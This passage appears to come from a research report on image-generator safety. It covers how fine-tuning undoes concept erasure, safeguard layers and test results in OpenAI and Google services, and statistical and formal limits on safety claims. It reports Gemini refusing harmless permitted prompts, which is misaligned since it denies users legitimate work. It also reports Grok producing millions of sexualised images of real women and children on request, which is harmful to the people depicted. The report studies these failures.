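| ESD | 2 | 6–24 | 20 | 46–60 |
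| UCE | 8 | 10–14 | 36 | 42–56 |
| SPM | 22 | 24–30 | 60 | 60–68 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 | 28–32 | 64 | 56–70 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 10–14 | 10 | 38–48 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 4–8 | 36 | 34–56 |
| SHACE | 0 | 2–6 | 10 | 16–22 |

SHACE did best overall, and it also beat ResAlign with two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose the heads. Its lead over ResAlign on standard prompts is small. Those rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 images per test, so the gap may be only one or two images. Its lead on adversarial prompts is more convincing.

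The explanation based on stable heads has weaker support. With no heads frozen, guns returned in 34% of images on standard prompts after one kind of fine-tuning. Freezing the 30 most stable heads cut this to 6%, but freezing 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones cut it to 4%. Freezing the stable heads worked better on adversarial prompts, where guns appeared in 16% of images, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable ones, but most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning.

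Kim and colleagues propose Modular LoRA, which stores the safety edit in a separate add-on. The developer removes the add-on before fine-tuning, so the training can't reverse the edit, and reattaches it afterwards. They report that this preserves safety better than ordinary fine-tuning. The method suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, but anyone can leave the add-on off if the weights are published.

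Robustness can also mean safety that holds across different layers of the network and kinds of harm, as in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, SafeDIG, cut the share of FLUX.1 images flagged as unsafe from 24.7% to 11.5%, but that result does not show how fine-tuning affects safety. Four earlier methods left the share between 21.0% and 30.1%. A method that barely works before fine-tuning can show little drift afterwards, so drift is informative only alongside the harmfulness before fine-tuning.

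### Can a developer answer for every later change?

Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider loses control of a model after release, and that neither SHACE nor other weight-editing methods can guarantee protection against someone deliberately retraining the erased concept. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) takes a similar view of immunization, the practice of preparing a model in advance to resist harmful fine-tuning. It would be unreasonable to hold a developer to a guarantee that no known method can provide.

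Harmless fine-tuning is different because developers know it will happen. They can't test hundreds of thousands of add-ons, let alone combinations of them, which SPQR doesn't cover either. But before release they can fine-tune the model in several common ways and publish the harmful-image rates before and after fine-tuning. The safety claim would then cover only those kinds of fine-tuning.

The person who publishes an adapted model can also test it, and is often the first person able to do so. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service have the least excuse for not testing, because they run the training themselves and keep the weights. Kim and colleagues warn that filtering customers' training images isn't enough, since harmless images can also weaken safety. Such a company would therefore need to repeat its safety test on the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it.

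## Image services in public use: Gemini in 2024 and later cases

Most people use image models through a service such as ChatGPT or Gemini, where other software controls what the model receives and which of its images reach the user. The company can change the results at any time by changing that software, without retraining the model.

### The layers around the model

DALL·E 3, a diffusion model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023, is a well-documented early example. A system card is a developer's report on a product's risks and safety tests, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists five safeguards outside the model:

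- ChatGPT could refuse to pass on a request.
- Classifiers checked the conversation for breaches of the usage rules.
- Blocklists stopped certain words and names.
- ChatGPT rewrote the prompt, adding detail, removing the names of public figures and describing brands in generic terms.
- Another classifier checked the finished image and could block it.

When the image classifier flagged sexual content that the user had not requested, the system ran the prompt again, steered the denoising away from such images, and showed the user the second result.

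Changing one of these layers can matter as much as retraining. OpenAI compared six ways of rewriting prompts to describe a wider range of people. The rewritten prompts scored between 60.8 and 77.1 on how well they followed the company's guidelines. OpenAI launched with a version that scored 64.0 because the higher-scoring ones were slower and more complex. Rewriting could also go too far, in one case adding a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to a scene about tiny potato kings.

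On 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, the first development version of the image filter caught one and the last caught 50. On a different test set, the last version wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless images, so some users would have lost acceptable pictures.

### What went wrong with Gemini

In February 2024, Google enabled its Gemini chatbot to create images of people. The chatbot used Imagen 2, which Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* describes as diffusion-based. Google said it had tested the model extensively with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It had also added safeguards against violent, offensive and sexual content, and filters to prevent images of named people.

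Users soon found another kind of failure. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini's apparent refusal to generate images of white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google paused Gemini's generation of all images of people.

On 23 February, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for prompts where a range is plainly wrong. Raghavan mentioned prompts that state what the person looks like, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", and prompts that place people in a particular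 cultural or historical context.

Prompts with a historical context are harder to handle because they restrict appearance only implicitly. "A Viking on a ship" doesn't mention ethnicity, so a simple rule that adds variety whenever a prompt doesn't specify appearance would treat it the same as "someone walking a dog". The system has to apply historical information about Vikings to distinguish the two prompts.

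The second fault, according to Raghavan, was that the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Rejecting requests that a service's own rules permit is called over-refusal.

Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed Imagen 2's weights, the instructions to Gemini or the wording of the prompts. Google also offered Imagen 2 through other products, which probably had the same fault if it was in the weights. If the fault was in the prompts, as with DALL·E 3's potato kings, a test of Imagen 2 alone would have missed it.

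An overall score could also easily have hidden the problem. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts about people, 20 of them with a historical setting. A system that gets all 20 wrong and everything else right scores 98%. A test that measured only the variety of people shown would be worse, because it would count the images of Black Nazi soldiers as successes.

### The return of the feature

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that changes would include "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in August 2024, first for paying subscribers and businesses, and only in English. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* describes the later release to free users.

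The feature now ran on Imagen 3, which Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) describes as a latent diffusion model, a type that works on compressed images. Google said in *New in Gemini* that it had also improved its evaluation sets, run red-teaming exercises and set clear product principles. The feature still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people, any images of children, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

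Google gave no error rate for historical prompts before or after these changes. The model, the tests and the product had all changed, so outsiders could not tell which change fixed the fault, or how completely.

### Testing variety and accuracy together

OpenAI has published results for both kinds of prompt that Gemini needed to tell apart. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL·E 3, a diffusion model, with 4o image generation, the autoregressive model that succeeded it in ChatGPT.

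To measure variety, OpenAI used prompts such as "a doctor", made 20 images for each, and counted the prompts that produced more than one gender or race. To measure accuracy, it used prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the context determines what people should look like, and counted how often the images matched.

| | DALL·E 3 | 4o |
|---|---|---|
| More than one gender in 20 images of an individual | 35% | 46% |
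| More than one race in 20 images of an individual | 52% | 85% |
| Expected appearance when the context fixes it | 92% | 97% |

Variety and accuracy both improved, so improving one doesn't have to worsen the other. OpenAI said 4o had saturated the accuracy test, although about one in 33 results was still wrong. OpenAI expects the model to produce something historically inaccurate when a user explicitly asks for it.

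The results for DALL·E 3 also depend heavily on the prompts and the surrounding system. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that DALL·E 3 tended by default to draw people who were white, young and female. In the 2025 test, 86% of its images of individuals showed men. The 2023 finding came partly from early users' requests, before OpenAI had adjusted the prompt rewriting, while the 2025 test used short prompts about people such as doctors.

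### Unsafe images and refused requests

System cards for image services usually report how often unsafe images get through. They report over-refusal less often, which matters because a service that refused every request would have a perfect safety score.

The DALL·E 3 system card describes an earlier test of images of public figures, which OpenAI's rules barred at the time. OpenAI took 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce such images. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, the image component refused another 29.0%, and about 0.7% produced a public figure. The remaining prompts produced images without one. These results are for the whole system, and OpenAI did not say how many of the refusals were unnecessary.

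For 4o, OpenAI measured both kinds of error on three sets of prompts. The first came from outside red teamers who tried to defeat the safeguards by hand. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into a test it could rerun. The second set contained conversations generated automatically from the company's rules, and the third contained prompts meant to reflect real use. The table shows the error rates, in per cent, with the prompt and image filters alone and with the chat model also able to refuse.

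| Prompts | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with chat refusals | Permitted requests refused, filters only | Permitted requests refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human red teamers | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Generated automatically | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

On the red teamers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse cut the unsafe share by 1.6 points but raised over-refusal by 8.5 points, an increase that the safety figures alone don't show. In realistic use, letting it refuse made little difference to either rate.

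With every layer active, the human prompts produced unsafe output more often than the automatic ones for violent, abusive or hateful images (4.8% against 3.2%) and for sexual images (2.1% against 0.8%). For instructions for illegal activities, the human prompts had the lower rate (0.1% against 2.3%), but there were only 25 of them. Marking 25 examples once each can't produce a rate of 0.1%, so OpenAI must have repeated the test or scored it in some other way.

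Even the "human" results come from replayed conversations scored by an automatic grader. These conversations are fixed, so they don't capture how a live attacker would see what the filter blocks and try something else.

Surprisingly, the realistic scenarios had the highest unsafe share, at 6.8%. They came from OpenAI's safety categories, so this can't be the failure rate for all the images people make in ChatGPT. But the result suggests that adversarial tests don't always measure the worst case, because prompts written to defeat the safeguards can miss ordinary requests that the safeguards handle badly.

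### Separating the model from the system

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, is more useful for verification because it counts unsafe images before and after filtering. If m is the share of generated images that are unsafe and d the share of those that the filters detect, then

unsafe images shown = m · (1 − d)

OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images through the ordinary mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before drawing. An automatic grader judged each image ten times and took the consensus. OpenAI ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode because the first run gave too few unsafe images to test the filters.

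| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Unsafe images that the image filter detected | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe images that the prompt filter detected | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Unsafe images that at least one filter detected | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe and undetected, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

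The two modes look almost equally safe in the last row because two differences offset each other. Thinking mode produced less than a third as many unsafe images per attempt, because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. But its filters missed about three times as large a share of the unsafe images it did produce. Perhaps the training had removed the obvious cases and left subtler ones that are harder to detect.

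This difference would matter if a filter failed. Without the image filter, unsafe images shown to users would make up 5.0% of all images in ordinary mode and 3.5% in thinking mode. Without either filter, the figures would be 22.0% and 6.7%. A buyer who plans to use the model with different filters needs these numbers more than the 99% safety rate that both modes achieved.

The filters also tended to miss some of the same images. If their errors in ordinary mode had been independent, about 20 of the 685 unsafe images would have passed both filters, but 27 did. Developers therefore can't estimate the combined protection from two filters by multiplying their separate error rates.

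### The September 2026 card

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, reports that 1.09% of adversarial prompts produced an unsafe image with one version of the model, Sunburst, and 1.41% with another, Flare. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Images 2.0's rate was 0.9% or less in the April card, so its measured rate nearly doubled without a new model. OpenAI cautions that the September results apply to a fixed test set and to the safeguards in place during the test. The prompts, the grader or the filters could explain the change. Anyone comparing Sunburst's September result with Images 2.0's April result would wrongly conclude that the newer model was less safe.

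Results for single categories are based on very few failures. For sexual images, the rate of unsafe images fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst. The percentages imply a set of 193 prompts, so the number of unsafe images fell from four to one. With Sunburst, the safeguards around the model blocked 89.1% of these prompts and only 10.4% led to a safe picture, so protection against sexual images depended almost entirely on those safeguards.

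Neither of these 2026 cards gives an over-refusal rate, though OpenAI published one for 4o the year before. The cards also don't state the models' architecture, so their results may not describe diffusion models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a card for Images 2.6.

Outside tests can produce much lower safety figures. *A Safety Report* tested two image services on a benchmark called T2ISafety, and judged 52% of outputs safe for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro tended to turn harmful prompts into milder pictures, while Seedream either blocked them or, if its filter failed, often produced highly toxic images. Like OpenAI's 99%, these figures describe whole services, but the prompts and definitions of "safe" differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

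None of these tests measures how many unsafe images the public receives, which also depends on how often people make such requests. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* gives the company's figure of more than 3 billion images a week. If one request in 10,000 resembled the adversarial prompts, Sunburst's rate of 1.09% would mean about 3,300 unsafe images a week. The one in 10,000 is invented, and the true figure would have to come from OpenAI's records.

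### Grok: measurements from live use

Researchers could measure the misuse of Grok directly because much of it happened in public. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company that owns the social network X. It has an account on X, and in late December 2025 users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children, often by removing their clothes. The account posted the results publicly.

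On 31 December, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Demand had grown 14-fold, so a test based on December's requests could not have represented those made in January.

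Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the research organisation AI Forensics, covered the first days of the surge. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which Musk had sued in 2023, took a random sample.

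| | Dates | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |

Conger and colleagues estimated from their share that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the total number of images as 4.6 million, so the CCDH's share implies that about 3 million were sexualised. The estimates differ mostly because the CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Random error in its sample is less than one percentage point.

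The judging was also partly automatic. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that the CCDH used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which achieved an F1 score of 95%, and that people checked the images of children. They confirmed 101 such images in the sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

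These figures aren't comparable with the 1% failure rates in OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI counted breaches of its own rules among prompts it had chosen, while the CCDH counted sexualised images among everything that Grok posted. The CCDH figure reflects the actual mix of requests, which no system card captures. But it leaves out requests that Grok refused and images that users made in private, so it can't show how often the safeguards worked.

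The case provides little evidence about diffusion models in particular, because Conger and colleagues do not identify the model that altered the photographs. xAI described an earlier Grok image model, Aurora, as autoregressive when introducing it in December 2024.

### What X restricted and what remained

On 8 January, X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, X said that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still putting women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

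Removing images that Grok had already posted was also a problem. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even when X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still view it.

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The law mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through search, so Ofcom could have powers over a picture on X but not over the same picture in the standalone service. Britain's privacy regulator began a separate inquiry into X and xAI, including whether Grok had adequate safeguards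 against harmful altered images.

According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom also planned to audit X and Grok in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, gives no results from that audit. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content but had not yet decided whether X broke the law.

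### Policy choices and failures

When a service produces an objectionable image, its operator may have chosen to allow it, or the system may have failed to follow the operator's rules. Retraining can fix a system that fails to follow the rules, but it can't resolve disagreement about what the rules should be.

People can reasonably disagree about Google's policy of showing a range of people for general prompts. The images of Black Nazi soldiers were a failure by Google's own standard, since Raghavan wrote that the company wanted historical images to be accurate. The refusals to show white people were also a failure, because Google said it had not intended Gemini to refuse images of any group.

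A change of policy can change whether an image counts as an error, as OpenAI's rules on public figures show. The rules for DALL·E 3 barred pictures of public figures, so a realistic portrait of a president counted as an error. With 4o, OpenAI allowed pictures of adult public figures, subject to its other rules and to an opt-out, so the same portrait would count as correct. A benchmark that applied one fixed rule to both services would score one of them wrongly.

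Over-refusal can also be deliberate. At 4o's launch, OpenAI barred edits to photographs of children and set its classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. The classifier found 97% of the photographs of children in OpenAI's test, but 20% of the images it labelled as photographs of children were not. Some adults would therefore have been unable to edit pictures of themselves. OpenAI accepted this because it considered missing a photograph of a child much worse.

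Grok often did what the user asked, so it could have scored highly on a measure of how well images matched their prompts. The person harmed was usually the one in the photograph, whose preferences are not part of that measure. Many of the images also broke the stated rules of X, which said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The leotards are harder to classify, because X had barred "revealing clothing such as bikinis" and nobody can calculate a failure rate for that rule without first deciding whether a leotard is revealing.

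## What sampling and proof can guarantee

A clean test sets an upper limit on how often a model fails, if certain assumptions about the prompts, the judge and the running system hold. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, but so far such proofs work only for small networks or for properties that can be written as a formula.

### What 1,000 clean images show

Suppose a tester generates n images, each from a new random prompt and a new seed, and a perfect judge finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

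(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 randomly sampled images contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would produce about 3,000 failures in a million images. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 images with no failures, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. A single failure among 1,000 images raises the limit to 0.47%.

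The 95% refers to the test procedure. A model that fails on 0.3% of images has a 5% chance of passing, so if a developer tests 20 versions that are all this bad, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The limit is therefore valid only if the developer decides in advance what to test or corrects for the number of attempts.

### Why ten seeds per prompt are not ten tests

A test with 100 prompts and ten seeds each also produces 1,000 images, but they are not 1,000 independent tests. Suppose 1% of prompts fail on every seed and the rest never fail. There is a 37% chance that 100 random prompts include none of the failing ones, so the test finds no failures. With 1,000 different prompts and one seed each, that chance is 0.004%.

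If the prompt alone determines whether an image fails, the extra seeds add nothing, so the test has only 100 independent observations and the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.3%. If every prompt has the same failure rate, all 1,000 images count as independent observations. Real models fall between these two cases, so the safe choice is to count prompts. Extra seeds still help find prompts that fail only occasionally.

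*InGuard* (2026), which tests five recent image models on risky and harmless prompts, used seed 42 for every image. Each model therefore started every image from the same noise, while users' images start from many different noises. A limit calculated from such a test would cover other seeds only if failures didn't depend on the starting noise.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An automatic judge also makes mistakes. In the SPQR benchmark's human check, the judges flagged 10% of safe images (the false positive rate, FPR) and missed 11% of unsafe ones (the false negative rate, FNR). If θ is the true failure rate, the share of images flagged is

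flagged = (1 − FNR) · θ + FPR · (1 − θ)

With these error rates, 10.0% of images are flagged for a model that never fails, and 10.8% for a model that fails 1% of the time. In a test of 1,000 images, the flagged share has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the test could not distinguish the two models.

Solving for θ gives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper:

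θ = (flagged − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade text, and the arithmetic is the same for images. The table shows how a small mistake in the tester's value for one of the error rates changes the estimate when 10.8% of images are flagged.

| FPR used | FNR used | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.0% |
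| 0.09 | 0.11 | 2.2% |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.1% |

An error of one point in the false positive rate more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while an error of ten points in the false negative rate barely changes it. This is because nearly all the images are safe, so nearly all the judge's mistakes are false alarms. To measure a false positive rate of 10% with a standard error of 0.1 points, people would have to label about 90,000 safe images.

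*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for when the judge's error rates are estimated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction for judge error becomes unstable when its denominator is small. It also points out that using the same error rates for several models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on all of them. GenEval's drift shows that this assumption can fail badly.

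False positives may be much rarer on ordinary prompts. The judge in *InGuard*, Qwen3.7-Plus, flagged 0.03% to 3.20% of images in the harmless categories, depending on the category and the model. *InGuard* did not measure false positives separately, but if nearly all those images were safe, the false positive rate can't have been much higher than the flagged share. The hundredfold range suggests that a single correction for false positives would not suit every category.

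Having people review the flagged images is often cheaper. At a false positive rate of 10%, they would review about 100 images in a test of 1,000. If they find them all safe, only missed failures remain a concern, and a false negative rate of 0.11 raises the upper limit from 0.30% to 0.34%.

The tester still has to know how many failures the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a judge's report of 0% failures puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. If human reviewers find that a judge catches only one failure in five, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5% even when the judge flags none of 1,000 images.

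### Carrying a limit over to new prompts

Suppose 1% of real prompts are of a kind that the test never sampled, and the test set a limit of 0.3% on the rest. In the worst case, every untested prompt fails, and the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.3%

More testing of the familiar prompts could never bring this limit below 1%.

The mix of prompts can also change without any new kinds appearing. If no kind is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate under test conditions. With k = 5, an upper limit of 0.3% becomes 1.5%. To use this rule, the tester must get a credible value for k from records of real requests.

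A limit carries over to new prompts only if three conditions hold, and the test result can't establish any of them. The new prompts must come from the tested distribution or differ from it by a known amount. The model, settings, prompt rewriter and filters must stay the same. The judge must make mistakes about as often on the new images as it did on the old ones.

Attackers break the first assumption because they search for prompts that fail. If a 0.3% failure rate came from three prompts in every 1,000 failing on every seed, someone trying prompts at random would find one after about 330 attempts on average.

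### Guarantees for a service that can decline

A service can offer a stronger guarantee if it is allowed to return nothing. Conformal risk control methods use held-out examples to set a threshold that keeps the average loss on released outputs below a chosen limit. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies them to image generators that make several attempts at each prompt.

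In their main experiment, FLUX.1-dev generates up to 16 images for a GenEval 2 prompt. One vision-language model scores each image, and the service releases the first one that passes a threshold, or none. To choose the threshold, SHIP runs this whole procedure on 400 held-out prompts, and a second vision-language model grades the released images. For each of 201 thresholds fixed in advance, it calculates

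upper limit = average loss + √( ln(1/δ′) / 2n )

- The loss is 1 minus the geometric-mean score from Soft-TIFA, GenEval 2's question-answering judge.
- n is the number of prompts for which the service released an image.
- δ′ is the permitted chance of error, 10%, divided by the 201 thresholds. This corrects for choosing among them.

SHIP then picks the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is at most 0.30. In 200 random divisions of the prompts, the average loss on the test half never exceeded 0.30, and its mean was 0.148. However, the service released an image for only 39% of prompts. With about 156 releases out of 400, the square-root term is 0.156, so the measured loss must be below about 0.14 to certify 0.30. The formula is poorly suited to rare failures. Even with one threshold and no failures, a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.3% would require about 166,000 images.

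Testing the whole procedure matters because repeated attempts change which prompts get an image. Suppose half the prompts are easy and pass 90% of the time, and half are hard and pass 10% of the time. Hard prompts account for 10% of released images with one attempt and 45% with 16 attempts. If 5% of passing images are wrong for easy prompts and 60% for hard prompts, the overall error rate rises from about 10% to 30%, even though the threshold stays the same.

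Yin and colleagues measured the same effect. They set one threshold by treating 6,400 images from 400 prompts as independent, although images from the same prompt are related. The released images had an average loss of 0.310, which is too close to the target to prove that the loss exceeded it. Calibrating on the whole procedure reduced the loss to 0.162. The threshold from this calibration was less strict than the certified version, and people who checked the released images still found at least one error in 28% of them.

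The guarantee also covers only the average loss. For prompts with nine or ten requirements, the service released an image 5% of the time, and the loss was 0.398. When Yin and colleagues reused a threshold from GenEval 2 on four other prompt sets, with one image per prompt, the loss rose from 0.128 to between 0.144 and 0.294. All four losses were below 0.30, but the theorem did not guarantee this because it assumes that calibration and future prompts come from the same distribution.

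Some other theorems about diffusion models also do not establish safety in use. *SPOT* (2026) has a theoretical result about moving risky prompts to the nearest safe ones, but its working method only approximates this move by choosing among rewrites that a language model suggests. *Denoising growth complexity* (2026) shows how to certify that a sampler takes enough steps to be accurate, but an accurate sampler will still produce harmful images if the distribution it samples from contains them.

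### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can prove that small changes to an input won't change a classifier's answer. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of the copies would get the winning label, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, R is 0.64. If the pixel values of a 224 × 224 colour image run from 0 to 1, spreading a change of that size evenly over the image would alter each value by less than half of one of the usual 256 brightness levels.

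*Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a version in which a diffusion model removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier. The certificate covers the stability of the classifier's label, not the images a diffusion model generates. It could help show that tiny pixel changes won't get an unsafe picture past a filter, but only if the filter classifies the original as unsafe.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

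A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. Even for simple networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, this problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. Practical tools therefore calculate limits on each layer's output that may be wider than necessary.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how a verification method can overestimate the range of a network's outputs. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these results to get 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. A method that treats the two results as unrelated gives −4 to 4, twice the true width. Such errors grow with depth,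 and more precise methods need far more memory. One test network with a single hidden layer had about 4 GB of weights but needed almost 27 GB of memory to check.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks in this year's contest for verification tools. The table compares three of them with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was not in the contest. A network's inclusion doesn't mean that the tools succeeded in verifying it.

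| Network | Parameters | Input numbers that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator in the contest | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser | About 860 million | 16,384, plus the prompt |

The contest's image generator is a GAN, an older type of model that makes an image in one pass, while a diffusion model runs its network dozens of times for each image. The images are at most 64 × 64 pixels, and each test lets the five inputs vary only within small ranges. The designers made the transformers small so that verification would be feasible.

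Tools that check a network's actual floating-point code only work on much smaller networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the upper end of what these tools can handle. Most methods for larger networks assume exact arithmetic, so rounding can affect results very close to the boundary.

These limits may change quickly. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, did most of the work over two months on Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 contest.

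Researchers have also verified very small diffusion models. Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, trained models to generate paths through simple two-dimensional scenes, such as a maze. Their method finds boxes of starting noise for which a verifier can prove that every path avoids the walls. It then draws noise only from those boxes, so the paths it generates always avoid the walls.

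One verification pass took about 120 minutes, compared with two minutes for a GAN, even with only six denoising steps and the randomness removed from sampling. The diffusion experiment could not be run on a three-dimensional drone task. Restricting the noise also limits the certified model to a small part of what the original could generate.

### Cert-LAS: one certificate in full

A full-sized image generator can be certified if the property is narrow enough. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, May 2026) certifies a watermark that helps an owner prove that someone has copied a model.

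The owner keeps a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a private classifier. The classifier adds noise to an image, predicts that noise once with the prompt "a photo of a cat" and once with "a photo of a dog", and chooses the label with the smaller error. The owner then trains the public model so that its cat pictures still look normal to people but shift the classifier's result slightly towards "dog".

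To check a suspected copy, a trusted authority obtains its weights and makes M versions with random noise added to them. It generates N images from each and calculates W, the share that give the watermark response. Ordinary models give that response sometimes too, so the authority also finds an upper limit ζ on the share for an unmarked model. It declares a match if

W − ζ > t · √( [ W(1 − W) + ζ(1 − ζ) ] / MN )

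where t sets the significance level. In one set of tests, the unmarked model's share was 12.5% and W had to exceed 42.6%. The formula is an approximation that treats all M × N images as independent, although many come from the same noisy version of the weights.

The certificate then states how much a thief can change the weights without destroying the watermark. The size of a change is

D = √( Σ ‖δ_l‖² / σ_l² )

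where δ_l is the change to layer l and σ_l is the amount of noise used for that layer. Suppose at least a share P of the noisy versions give the watermark response on at least a share s of their images. A simplified form of the theorem guarantees a match for every change up to size D if

s · Φ( Φ⁻¹(P) − D ) > τ

where τ is the threshold for W. With s = P = 0.9 and τ = 0.426, this holds for D up to 1.35. The full theorem combines many values of s, and Qi and colleagues report a certified radius of 1.48 at the standard noise level.

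That radius is very small. If every layer had the average noise level of 0.01, the certificate would cover a total change of about 0.015. Changing each of the denoiser's 860 million weights by 0.00001 would produce a total change of about 0.29, almost 20 times as much. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore easily exceed what the theorem covers.

In experiments, the watermark survived much larger changes. After 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on four datasets, the detection rate was at least 99.1%, with a false alarm rate of one in a million. After a deliberate attack with a total change of up to 0.8, the rate was 96.5%. These results are good, but they cover only the changes tested, and a stronger attack might lower the detection rate further.

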